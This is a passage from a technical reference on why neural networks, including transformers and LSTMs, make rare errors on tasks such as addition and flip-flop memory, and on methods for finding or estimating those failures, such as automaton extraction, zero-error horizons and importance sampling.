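| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy with a weak L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy with a weak L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

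The two networks have nearly the same cross-entropy, but both penalties are much lower for the trained one. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached a slightly lower cross-entropy of 0.357 but got only 65% of the predictable symbols right on test strings with n up to 1,500. The best trained network got 77% right and the hand-built one 100%. A network can reach a lower training loss than the exact solution by fitting chance patterns in the sample, such as slightly too many short strings.

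### Charging for information instead of size

The last row of the table uses minimum description length (MDL), which adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to encode the data using the network. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. In their code, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.317, or 317/1000, takes 41. The objective therefore penalises needlessly precise weights more than large whole-number ones.

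Under this objective, the hand-built network was the lowest point in the region Lan and colleagues plotted. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random step turns short fractions into long ones, so almost any network with whole-number weights would look like a minimum. The comparison with the trained network is more informative, since the exact solution scores best under MDL but worst under the usual penalties. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive and that some imperfect network might have an even shorter description.

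*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) had already used MDL to find networks from scratch, letting the number of units, the connections and the type of each unit vary along with the weights. From 100 examples of addition, the search found a network with 100% test accuracy, while the best of the conventional recurrent networks reached 75%. The networks were small enough for people to understand, and the paper proves that several of them are correct on every possible input, including networks for addition, strings of n a's and n b's, and correctly nested brackets of one kind.

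The method did not always succeed. It reached only 99.9% on strings with equal numbers of a's, b's, c's and d's with 500 examples, and 99.3% on strings with two kinds of brackets with 20,000. The paper gives no proof that either network is correct. Lan, Geyer and colleagues also chose which network to report by its test performance. Choosing by training score would have lowered one of the perfect results to 97.6%.

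The main obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires. Description length jumps when a weight changes from 1/2 to 501/1000, so it has no useful gradient. The 2021 paper used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better of two networks, makes a random change to the copy and discards the worse one. Each run kept a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, or about 3 billion candidates for a network with a handful of units, so this kind of search is infeasible for a large language model.

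### When ordinary training succeeds

Gradient descent can sometimes train a network to make no errors too, especially when the trainer changes the data. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied answers every question in its domain correctly. Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder answered all 10,010 contest questions correctly after about five minutes of training on one graphics processor.

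Zarechnev attributes much of this success to training on many examples with long carries. At the start of training, 80% of the examples contained many carries, and that share fell steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. All three random seeds he tried with a 74-parameter version worked. Earlier, when 30% of the examples were carry-heavy and the schedule was different, only about one seed in ten had worked on a network of almost the same size.

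The old schedule removed carry-heavy examples as soon as more than 90% of digits were correct. When the share of these examples had been high, accuracy then fell, the schedule restored them, accuracy rose, and the schedule removed them again. The network apparently began to lose an ability that depended on rare inputs when those inputs became rare too early. This remedy also requires the trainer to know which inputs are hard, as they do for addition.

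The length of training can also matter. In one of Zarechnev's typical runs, the network got 50% to 70% of digits right in the first 20,000 steps but almost no complete answers. The share of complete answers it got right then jumped above 90% within a few thousand steps. Anyone who stopped before the jump would have concluded that the network could not learn addition. But Zarechnev found a shorter schedule more stable, because the weight changes shrank sooner, which helped to keep the solution in place.

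Trainers can also break the task into steps. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic puzzles like Van den Broeck's, but included the intermediate deductions in the examples. Accuracy rounded to 100% on puzzles from the generator used in training and was 99.9% on puzzles from the other generator. This largely removed the failure BERT had shown, but the network was still not exact.

On small domains, testing every input can show whether a trained network is exact. *NCPU* (2026) does this for trained adders that compute by repeatedly updating a grid. Of 13 networks for 4-bit numbers, 11 were right on all 256 pairs of inputs, and the other two each failed on one. Two networks for 8-bit numbers failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. For either one, a test of 10,000 random pairs would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing every error. Even the 11 networks with no errors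 are exact only if someone reads the answer within the number of updates used in training, because they don't hold the correct sum indefinitely.

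## Why do transformers make rare errors on a one-bit memory task?

Remembering a single bit is much simpler than adding numbers, but transformers trained to do it also make rare errors. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, named their test after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each test string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit that follows it, i (ignore) leaves the memory unchanged, and r (read) asks for the stored bit. In the string

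w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r

the answer is 1, because the last write stored a 1 and the later zeros follow ignore instructions. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. Any earlier reads appear in the string together with their correct answers.

The carry in addition works like this one-bit memory. A column writes a 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more and a 0 if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, the column passes on the carry it received, just as an ignore instruction leaves the memory unchanged. A carry cascade is therefore a write of 1 followed by a run of ignore instructions.

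Many other algorithms depend on stored bits. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows how to build any finite automaton from flip-flops and machines whose steps can all be undone. Flip-flops alone are enough to build a large class of automata. Parity is outside this class because each 1 flips the state and a second flip restores it.

Liu and colleagues count anything below 100% accuracy as a failure, because small error rates add up when an algorithm uses many flip-flops, just as per-digit errors do in long answers.

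### Common strings in training, rare ones in the test

The main transformer in the study had six layers and 19 million weights. Liu and colleagues trained it on 160,000 random strings of 512 symbols, each made up of 256 instructions and their bits. About 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads.

A network can copy the answer from either the latest read or the latest write, so it needs a long memory only when a read follows a long run of ignores. In the training distribution, the 50 instructions before a read are all ignores with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Only about 50 of the 4.2 million reads in the whole training run would be like this.

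Liu and colleagues made rare patterns common by changing the proportions of the instructions. In their sparse test strings, 98% of the instructions were ignores, which raised the probability of 50 ignores in a row to 36%. In their dense strings, only 10% were ignores, so an average string contained about 115 writes instead of 26. A model had to give about 350,000 answers on each of the two test sets.

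On strings like those in training, nearly all the transformers answered all 26,508 reads correctly. By the rule of three, a perfect score means only that a network's error rate is below about 1 in 8,800, with 95% confidence. A network that failed after every run of 50 ignores could easily get the same score, because such runs are rare in these strings.

The transformers made scattered errors on the sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same run. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the training data was enough to change the error rate.

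A short memory does not explain these errors. A network that used only the last few symbols would have to guess after a long run of ignores, but the transformers were usually right on sparse strings, which contain such runs. They also made errors on dense strings, where the answer is usually nearby.

Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, the gated recurrent network described earlier, with one layer and 133,000 weights. They trained it on only a twentieth as many strings as the transformers. In all 100 runs, it made no errors on either test set.

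The LSTM's design suits this task. Its gates f and i let it replace the stored value at a write (f near 0, i near 1) and keep it otherwise (f near 1, i near 0). The network only needs to preserve the sign of that value. A gate of f = 0.993 loses too much for counting, but it still leaves 3% of the stored value after 510 symbols. The sign is then correct as long as the ignored bits have added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks might fail over much longer distances.

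### Attention spreads over more positions

A transformer can also represent the exact rule. Liu and colleagues construct one with two layers and a single attention head (one attention operation) in each. The first layer marks every bit that follows a write. The second scores marked bits much higher than other positions, and later positions slightly higher than earlier ones, so the latest written bit scores highest.

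Softmax, however, never gives the highest-scoring position all of the attention. Suppose its score is Δ higher than the scores of n other positions, which are all equal. Its share is then

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

For a fixed gap Δ, this share falls as n grows, an effect known as attention dilution. Let a stored 1 count as +1 and a stored 0 as −1, and let the sign of the head's weighted average decide the answer. With a gap of 5 and a stored 1, the results are:

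| Other positions | Share of the correct position | Average if all the other bits are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | +0.50 (right) |
| 500 | 23% | −0.54 (wrong) |

This head is exact with up to 148 other positions, because e⁵ is about 148.4 and they can't outweigh the correct position even if they all hold the opposite bit. With 500 other positions, it fails only if at least 325 of them hold the opposite bit. That happens in fewer than one in a billion random bit strings, so a random test would almost certainly miss the problem. A structured test input, such as a single 1 followed by 500 ignored zeros, would reveal it.

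A larger gap fixes the problem at any given length. *Sessa* (2026) proves that the correct position gets a share of at least 1 − δ if Δ ≥ log(n/δ). For a share of 99%, the gap must be at least 8.5 with 50 other positions and 10.8 with 500. But for any fixed gap, a long enough string will dilute the attention again. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay within fixed limits, every position's share shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

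Dilution does not always cause a wrong answer. A network can remove the ignored bits from the average by representing them as zeros, and a later layer can then rescale the weakened signal. Dilution then depends on the number of competing writes, so Liu and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause of the errors on dense strings. Greater length cannot explain the errors in their main tests, because the training and test strings were equally long.

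A different task gives more direct evidence that soft averaging can spoil a correct calculation. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. One type of network compared items correctly but counted the results softly, and its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. With the same weights but a hard count, its accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size tested.

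Hard selection doesn't correct inaccurate scores, though. Mohsenvand also found ordinary softmax networks whose scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors made no difference with 16 items, but they determined which item the network selected when thousands had similar priorities.

### Sharp attention can select the wrong position

An attention head that puts all its weight on one position avoids dilution, but it must choose the right position. In a simplified example, suppose a read at position T gives each earlier position j the score

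score(j) = 2T wⱼ + (1 + κT) j

where wⱼ is 1 if position j holds a write and 0 otherwise. (Here each write is a single symbol that includes its bit.) If κ = 0, the rule is exact at every length. Every write scores more than 2T, every other position scores less than T, and the latest write scores highest.

The number κ measures an unwanted interaction between the position of the read and the position it attends to. A small value does no harm at T = 500, but at T = 2,000 it causes one of two errors:

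- If κ = 0.001, the score is 4,000wⱼ + 3j. A lone write at position 1 scores 4,003, but an ignore at position 1,999 scores 5,997, so the head selects a position that says nothing about the stored bit.
- If κ = −0.001, the score is 4,000wⱼ − j. Writes still beat ignores, but the earliest write now beats the latest.

Liu and colleagues prove that a one-layer, one-head transformer whose position signal grows linearly can work at every length only if κ is exactly zero. A value close to the exact one is enough on a limited domain but not on an unlimited one, as with the two coefficients in ARC's ten-weight network. In this example, both faulty heads are exact for reads before position 1,000.

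Small trained networks made two kinds of error. One network, trained on strings of 500 instructions, was tested on a string with two early writes followed by 800 ignores. Its attention stayed on the correct write at first, then drifted to recent positions that held no information. Another network confidently selected an early write instead of the latest one. This may be because every later position can attend to the early ones, so early positions receive more attention during training.

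*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) gives a related theoretical reason. Soft attention with fixed precision is only as powerful as hard attention that breaks ties by choosing the earliest position, so it cannot find the latest write by itself. Position signals that favour recent symbols can help compensate.

It is less clear how much either mechanism contributes to the errors of the 19-million-weight transformer. Larger networks often spread their attention over many positions and still answered correctly. Sometimes they gave more attention to a wrong position than to the right one, and later calculations removed that position's effect. Their attention patterns alone therefore don't explain why a particular answer was wrong.

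### Remedies tried on 10,625 transformers

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, with at least 25 runs for each remedy because results varied widely between seeds. Three to ten times more training, on new strings or repeated ones, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Network size had no consistent effect.

Regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on fragile details, helped more. The most effective single form was randomly setting half of the numbers in the input vectors to zero during training, which reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. On dense strings, fixed position signals worked better than learned ones.

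Liu and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalized spread-out attention. This made attention much sharper and cut errors by roughly a factor of ten, but it also produced some of the heads that selected the wrong write. Combining the best methods gave the lowest error rates but did not eliminate errors.

Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings worked best by a wide margin. Six of 25 runs made no detected errors, and the others made far fewer than before. But sparse and dense strings were no longer rare in training, so the scores do not measure how the networks would handle patterns that are rare in the new mixture.

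A language model can also write out the stored bit after every instruction, so it never has to look far back. Liu and colleagues accept that this works well on long synthetic strings. Writing out the bit cannot help when the flip-flop is part of a calculation the model performs inside a single step.

### Does the 2023 conclusion still hold?

Later studies confirm that ordinary transformers do not reliably learn the flip-flop from common strings. But they challenge Liu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that only recurrence and training on rare strings work perfectly. At least one new form of attention has passed all three tests, and some recurrent networks have failed on longer strings.

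Most large language models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates vectors by an amount that depends only on the distance between two positions. *PaTH Attention* (2025) makes this transformation depend on the symbols in between as well, so a later write can change how strongly a read matches an earlier one. The paper compares four kinds of attention in transformers with one layer and two heads, giving these error rates:

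| Attention | Ordinary strings | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Stick-breaking attention and the Forgetting Transformer both give more weight to recent positions, but this barely helped on sparse strings. PaTH had an error rate roughly 400,000 times lower than RoPE's, but it is still approximate because it got about one sparse read in a million wrong.

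*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) addresses both dilution and misdirected attention. Its method, threshold relative attention, first removes every position whose content score is zero or less, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. If only writes remain, the latest one is always at distance 1, however many ignores follow it.

Opper and colleagues tested four-layer transformers and counted a string as correct only if the whole answer was right. Transformers with threshold relative attention scored 100% on ordinary, sparse and dense strings in all four runs. Those with RoPE scored 100% on ordinary and dense strings but averaged 72.8% on sparse ones. Those with no explicit position signal scored 99.97% on sparse strings but only 0.15% on dense ones. Testing on only one kind of rare string could therefore have missed the errors of either of these last two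 networks.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) builds the required lookup into the architecture. Each position looks for earlier positions that match its binary code exactly and reads only the latest one. This rules out dilution, although the network must still learn the right codes. Brösamle did not test the design on flip-flop strings. In language modeling, the larger versions performed only as well as softmax transformers that had slightly more than half as many weights.

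Recurrence does not guarantee an exact solution either. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained small one-layer and two-layer versions of Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a simpler memory update rule than an LSTM's. Both scored 100% on strings of up to 50 symbols, but on strings of 51 to 100, the one-layer version scored 96.25% and the two-layer version 99.05%.

Zhou then added an undo instruction, which restores the previously stored bit. On strings with ten undos in a row, the two-layer network scored 41.1%, which is worse than guessing. It often flipped the current bit instead of recovering the earlier one. This shortcut works only when the last two writes stored different bits.

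Recurrent networks still have a clear advantage on some related tasks. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) adds recurrence to a transformer and trains it to compute parity on at most 40 bits. Two versions scored 100% on 256-bit inputs with every seed, while an ordinary transformer did no better than guessing. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a RoPE transformer also failed on parity beyond its training length, while two recurrent designs worked at length 1,000.

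Newer benchmarks do not always test for rare errors. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 architectures on 16 tasks, including the flip-flop. It draws test strings from the same distribution as the training strings and counts a task as solved at 90% accuracy. By that standard, the one-layer RoPE transformer in the table above would pass with 93.1% accuracy on ordinary strings, even though it gets 40.3% of sparse reads wrong.

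Researchers don't yet know whether the same mechanisms cause errors in large language models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave five language models stories about a light switch, in which Alice turned the light on or off while Bob ate fruit. Larger models did better, but all five became less accurate as the stories grew longer. Liu and colleagues suggested that faulty attention causes some of language models' reasoning errors, but they did not test this directly.

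*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) provides some indirect support. It assumes that small attention errors add up until they cross a threshold, and derives a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. With only two adjustable parameters, the formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on many repetitive tasks, though not all. The match is consistent with faulty attention, but other sources of accumulating error could produce a similar curve.

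## How can rare failures be found deliberately?

Random testing rarely finds a failure that affects one input in a million. A tester can instead construct inputs that look difficult, search for failures automatically, try every input up to some size, or estimate a failure rate from numbers inside the network. These methods support different conclusions:

| Method | Finds a concrete failure? | Gives a failure rate? | Rules out failures? |
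|---|---|---|---|
| Testing chosen classes of input | Yes, if a chosen class contains enough of them | Yes, for those classes | No |
| Automated search | Yes, if it succeeds | No | No |
| Testing every input up to a given size | Yes, if there is one in that range | Yes, in that range | Yes, in that range |
| Estimating from activations or weights | Usually not | Yes, approximately | No |

### Testing each difficulty class separately

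A tester who suspects that a class of inputs is hard can draw a fixed number of test inputs from that class, however rare it is. Liu and colleagues' sparse and dense flip-flop strings are tests of this kind.

Sums with long carries are easy to construct. For a carry through six columns of a ten-digit sum, the tester picks one of the four possible starting columns, gives it two digits that add up to at least 10, and makes the digits in each of the next six columns add up to 9. The other digits are random, and the tester discards any sum whose carry goes further than six columns.

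Suppose a tester gives an imaginary ten-digit adder 1,000 sums from each of five classes:

| Columns the longest carry passes through | Share of random sums | Wrong out of 1,000 | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 99.9998% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 9 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

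As in the five-digit example, a carry passes through at least k columns in about (10 − k) × 0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ of random sums. Subtracting the share for at least k + 1 columns gives the share for exactly k. Adding up the last column gives an error rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on random sums, or 1 in 4 million. About one in 400 random tests of 10,000 questions would contain any of these errors.

The zero in the first row is weak evidence because, by the rule of three, 1,000 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3% in that class. That is about 12,000 times the total from the other four classes. The test measures errors from long carries precisely, but it provides little information about failures that nobody suspected. Showing that ordinary sums contribute no more errors than long carries do would take about 12 million random questions.

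### Making rare inputs common, then reweighting

The tester doesn't need to divide the inputs into classes. Importance sampling draws questions from any distribution q that makes failures more common, then corrects for the change. With ρ for the original distribution and ℓ(x) marking wrong answers, as before, the average error is

A(ρ) = Σₓ ρ(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ q(x) [ρ(x)/q(x)] ℓ(x)

The tester therefore draws questions from q, counts each wrong answer as ρ(x)/q(x) of an error, and divides the total by the number of questions. On average, this gives the true error rate under ρ, provided that q can produce every input on which the network fails.

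For ten-digit addition, q might make each column sum to 9 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. A question in which k columns sum to 9 then has the weight

(0.1/0.8)ᵏ × (0.9/0.2)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

A wrong answer on a sum with k = 8 counts as only 0.0000012 of an error, because q produces such sums far more often than ρ does.

The weights become a problem if the network also fails on ordinary sums. About 74% of random sums have at most one column that sums to 9, but a test of 10,000 questions drawn from q has only a 4% chance of including any of them. The estimate would nearly always miss these failures. If the test did include a failure with k = 1, its weight would be about 95,000, and the estimated error rate would be 950%. The estimate is correct on average over many tests but inaccurate in almost any single one.

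Drawing half of the questions from the original distribution prevents this. The combined distribution gives every input at least half its original probability, so no weight can exceed 2.

### Searching for failures with an automaton

Both methods depend on someone suspecting that long carries are hard. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) presents a search that doesn't depend on this. It applies Angluin's method of learning by asking questions, with a trained recurrent network as the teacher. The network accepts or rejects each string, and the learner tries to build a finite automaton that does the same.

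The learning algorithm, L*, records the network's answers in a table. Each row is the beginning of a string and each column is an ending. If two beginnings get the same answers with every ending in the table, L* treats them as leading to the same internal state. Once the table is consistent, it defines an automaton.

L* then needs to know whether this automaton matches the network on every string, which the network can't tell it directly. Weiss and colleagues' solution is to build a second automaton from the network's hidden states:

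1. The program divides the space of possible hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of an automaton.
2. It explores this automaton alongside the one from L*, looking for a string on which they disagree.
3. It runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* adds the string to its evidence and proposes a new automaton.
4. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two and starts comparing again.

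The network and the proposed automaton give different answers on each string returned to L*. The network is wrong on that string only if its answer also differs from the target function's, so someone who knows the target has to check.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses in strings that could also contain the letters a to z. The network classified all 44,697 of its training strings correctly, including strings with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. The first automata from L* recognised balanced strings only up to a small depth, and each new disagreement extended that depth by one level. The ninth disagreement instead exposed an error in the network, which accepted a deep nest of unbalanced parentheses with the letter v inside. The search took about 42 seconds to find all nine disagreements.

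In 400 seconds, random sampling found only two disagreements and no mistakes by the network. With 28 symbols, there are about 300 trillion strings of length ten, and only one is five nested pairs of parentheses, so random strings hardly ever test deep nesting.

Other networks with perfect scores had simpler faults. One, trained to recognise basic email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another was supposed to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct automaton for this rule in under ten seconds. The search continued for another 85 seconds before finding that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

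If the search ends without finding a mistake, the network may still have one. Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network. When they trained networks on seven small benchmark languages, each search ended within two seconds with exactly the right automaton. But one of the seven networks had scored only 99.94% on a separate set of strings, so it had made mistakes that the search did not find.

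The search also becomes very slow when a network's behaviour is complicated. For the email network, L* had built an automaton with 134 states after about three minutes, and it was barely better than random guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues still consider such a result useful, because a network that had learned the simple rule would not need so many states.

Transformers don't have a hidden state that they update after each symbol, so the second automaton is harder to build. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers* describes two ways round this. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then uses the original method to extract an automaton from the imitation. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that this automaton describes the imitation rather than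 the transformer. It applies the queries directly to the transformer, on the grounds that a transformer that recognises this kind of language must already simulate an internal state. With either approach, a tester can confirm a suspected failure by running the transformer on the string.

### The zero-error horizon

Exhaustive testing can rule out failures, but only on a domain small enough to check. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, lets the model determine how far the test goes. The tester tries every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until the model makes a mistake. The zero-error horizon is the largest n for which the model solves every problem of size n or less:

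horizon = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

Here Tₙ is the set of all problems up to size n, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly. The model version, task and prompt are fixed, and the model always outputs its highest-scoring token.

The two imaginary adders from the start of this reference have very different horizons, although both get about 99.9% of random five-digit sums right. Let the size of a sum be the larger of its two numbers. The scattered adder would typically have a horizon of around 26, because it gets one sum in a thousand wrong and there are 676 sums up to that size. The short-carry adder's horizon is 5,000, because it gets all 25 million sums up to that size right and makes its first mistake on 5,001 + 4,999.

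Sato measured the horizons of GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025 version) without external tools. For multiplication, the instruction was "Answer with only the integer" and the input had the form "127*82=".

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | A failure at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity of the number of 1s | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | 0 (even) | 1 (odd) |
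| Balanced parentheses | Length of the string | 10 | A nest of 11 parentheses | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | Five points with links 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

In the last task, the model has to give the smallest number of colours needed so that no two linked points share a colour. The parentheses in the third task can't balance because there is an odd number of them. Sato found that in January 2026 the web version of GPT-5.2 often got the same kind of string wrong even when it reasoned step by step first, so the failure was not only a result of asking for an immediate answer.

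The amount of evidence behind these horizons varies a lot. The horizon of 126 means that GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 smaller products right, while the horizon of 4 for parity covers just 30 strings.

Sato argues that even if a calculator removes a model's limit on multiplication, the model must still decide when to use it and copy the result correctly, and might not use it for small numbers.

### Equal accuracy, different horizons

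Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The version with 72 billion weights made 141 mistakes and the one with 32 billion made 140, so both scored 98.6%. However, the larger model had a horizon of 42, compared with 33 for the smaller one.

The more accurate of two models can have the shorter horizon. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 75.9% and had a horizon of 20, while the 3-billion version scored 79.3% and had a horizon of 15.

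A long horizon is evidence that a model's mistakes are concentrated among larger numbers rather than scattered at random. If the 32-billion model's 140 mistakes were scattered at random over the whole table, the chance that none fell among the 1,089 products up to 33 × 33 would be less than 1 in 10 million.

Sato interprets this as a shift from memorised answers to a calculation that sometimes goes wrong. The mistakes support this reading. The 32-billion model first failed on 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986. The last digit of its answer was right, and a slip in long multiplication might produce the difference of 20. Sato found that the share of mistakes that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest.

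Increasing model size also helped less on products that involve a carry. In Sato's statistical model, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 6 for products without a carry, but only by about 4.2 for those with one. This evidence is indirect because Sato did not examine the calculations inside the networks.

### What a horizon depends on

Changing the wording of the prompt can change the horizon. Sato tried five prompts that all asked for the same products:

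| Qwen2.5 version | Horizons under the five prompts | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 22, 22, 22, 21, 22 | 21 |
| 14 billion | 26, 41, 41, 31, 43 | 26 |
| 32 billion | 33, 46, 33, 33, 33 | 33 |
| 72 billion | 42, 40, 40, 45, 43 | 40 |

With the second prompt, which began "You are a calculator", the 32-billion-parameter model had a longer horizon than the 72-billion-parameter one. A horizon therefore rules out failures only for the prompt the tester used. When mistakes would be dangerous, Sato recommends trying several prompts and taking the shortest horizon. This is more cautious, but an untested prompt could still give a shorter one.

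A single mistake can also greatly reduce the horizon. If a slight modification makes a model with a horizon of 100 fail on one problem of size 10, its horizon drops to 9, while its accuracy hardly changes. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, but it is a drawback when comparing models, because the horizon depends only on the smallest problem a model fails on and doesn't show how common failures are on larger ones.

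Sato argues that the horizon is less arbitrary than accuracy, which depends on the range of problems the tester chooses. In Sato's example, someone promoting the 7-billion model as a replacement for the 72-billion one could limit the test to small numbers, where the two score almost the same. But to measure the horizon, the tester still has to decide what makes one problem larger than another. By Sato's measure, 1 × 127 is larger than 126 × 126. Ordering the products by the number of carries would give a different horizon for the same model.

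### The cost of testing everything

The number of multiplication problems grows with the square of the horizon, and the number of parity problems doubles with each extra bit. Sato reduced the cost in several ways:

- The program gives the model a whole equation, such as 28 × 43 = 1204, and checks in one pass whether the model would have chosen each digit of the answer. If the model would have chosen a comma or a space instead, the program lets it write out its own answer.
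- It tests problems of several sizes together, which keeps the graphics processor busy.
- It processes text that many problems share, such as the instruction or "28 ×", only once.

Together, these steps made the measurement 6 to 11 times as fast for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The faster program does the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding changed under 1% of the results, but it changed none of the horizons.

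Even a tenfold speed-up extends the range that can be tested exhaustively by a factor of only about 3.2 for multiplication, and by about three bits for parity. A tester who works through sums in order of size needs 25 million of them to find the short-carry adder's first mistake, but one who thinks of long carries could find it with one sum, 5,001 + 4,999. Exhaustive testing is most valuable for small inputs, where it can find failures that no one would think to look for. Sato concludes that extending the range much further will probably require mathematical proof.

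### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Random sampling can estimate a failure rate only if the sample contains some failures. If the true rate is p and the sample has N questions, the typical error of the estimate, as a proportion of p, is about

1 / √(pN)

When a network's failure rate p is below 1/N, estimating it from N random questions gives a typical error larger than p itself, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. Reducing the typical error to 10% of p takes about 100/p questions, or 100 billion for a failure rate of one in a billion.

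Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate, with less computation, how often a small transformer would choose a particular token on random inputs from a known distribution. Their test covers three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later used the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

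Importance sampling methods search for inputs that trigger the rare token, for example by following the model's gradients, and reweight the inputs they find. When this works, it produces both an estimate of the token's probability and concrete examples.

The other group of methods extrapolates from activations. Quadratic logit decomposition runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into a part that affects the target token's score most directly and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how many of the n² combinations (100 million for 10,000 inputs) would produce the target token.

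This method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Suppose a strong push towards the target token nearly always comes with a remainder that pushes even more strongly towards another token. The real model would then almost never output the target. But the recombined activations would often pair a strong push with a remainder that doesn't outweigh it, so the estimate would be too high. Parulekar and Liu found that the method did overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

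Wu and Hilton found that both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu later reported that importance sampling's search often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so the estimate was exactly zero. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which can turn a zero into a positive number. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make that adjustment.

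Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. The program starts with many sets of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. It scores each set by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, the best other token.
2. It sets a threshold, discards the sets below it and records what fraction survived.
3. It copies the survivors and changes the copies slightly, rejecting any change that would take them below the threshold.
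4. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the target token is in the lead.

Multiplying the surviving fractions gives the probability. If half of the sets survive each round, 30 rounds give a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about 1 in a billion.

On average, these estimates were closer to the truth than those from an older method, quadratic logit decomposition, but they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how errors are weighted. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate.

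Neither activation method normally produces an input that a tester can try. The program may find activations that lead to the rare token but that no real input could cause. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. They have no results for larger models or natural text.

Applying these methods to addition would also take extra work. The test concerns a fixed output token, but whether a digit is correct depends on the sum, so a program would have to track the correct answer alongside the activations.

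### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC's calculation for the ten-weight network used no sample inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), ARC researchers extend this idea to fully connected networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. The program starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for the activations, layer by layer. It tracks the activations' averages, how pairs vary together, and higher-order measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution.

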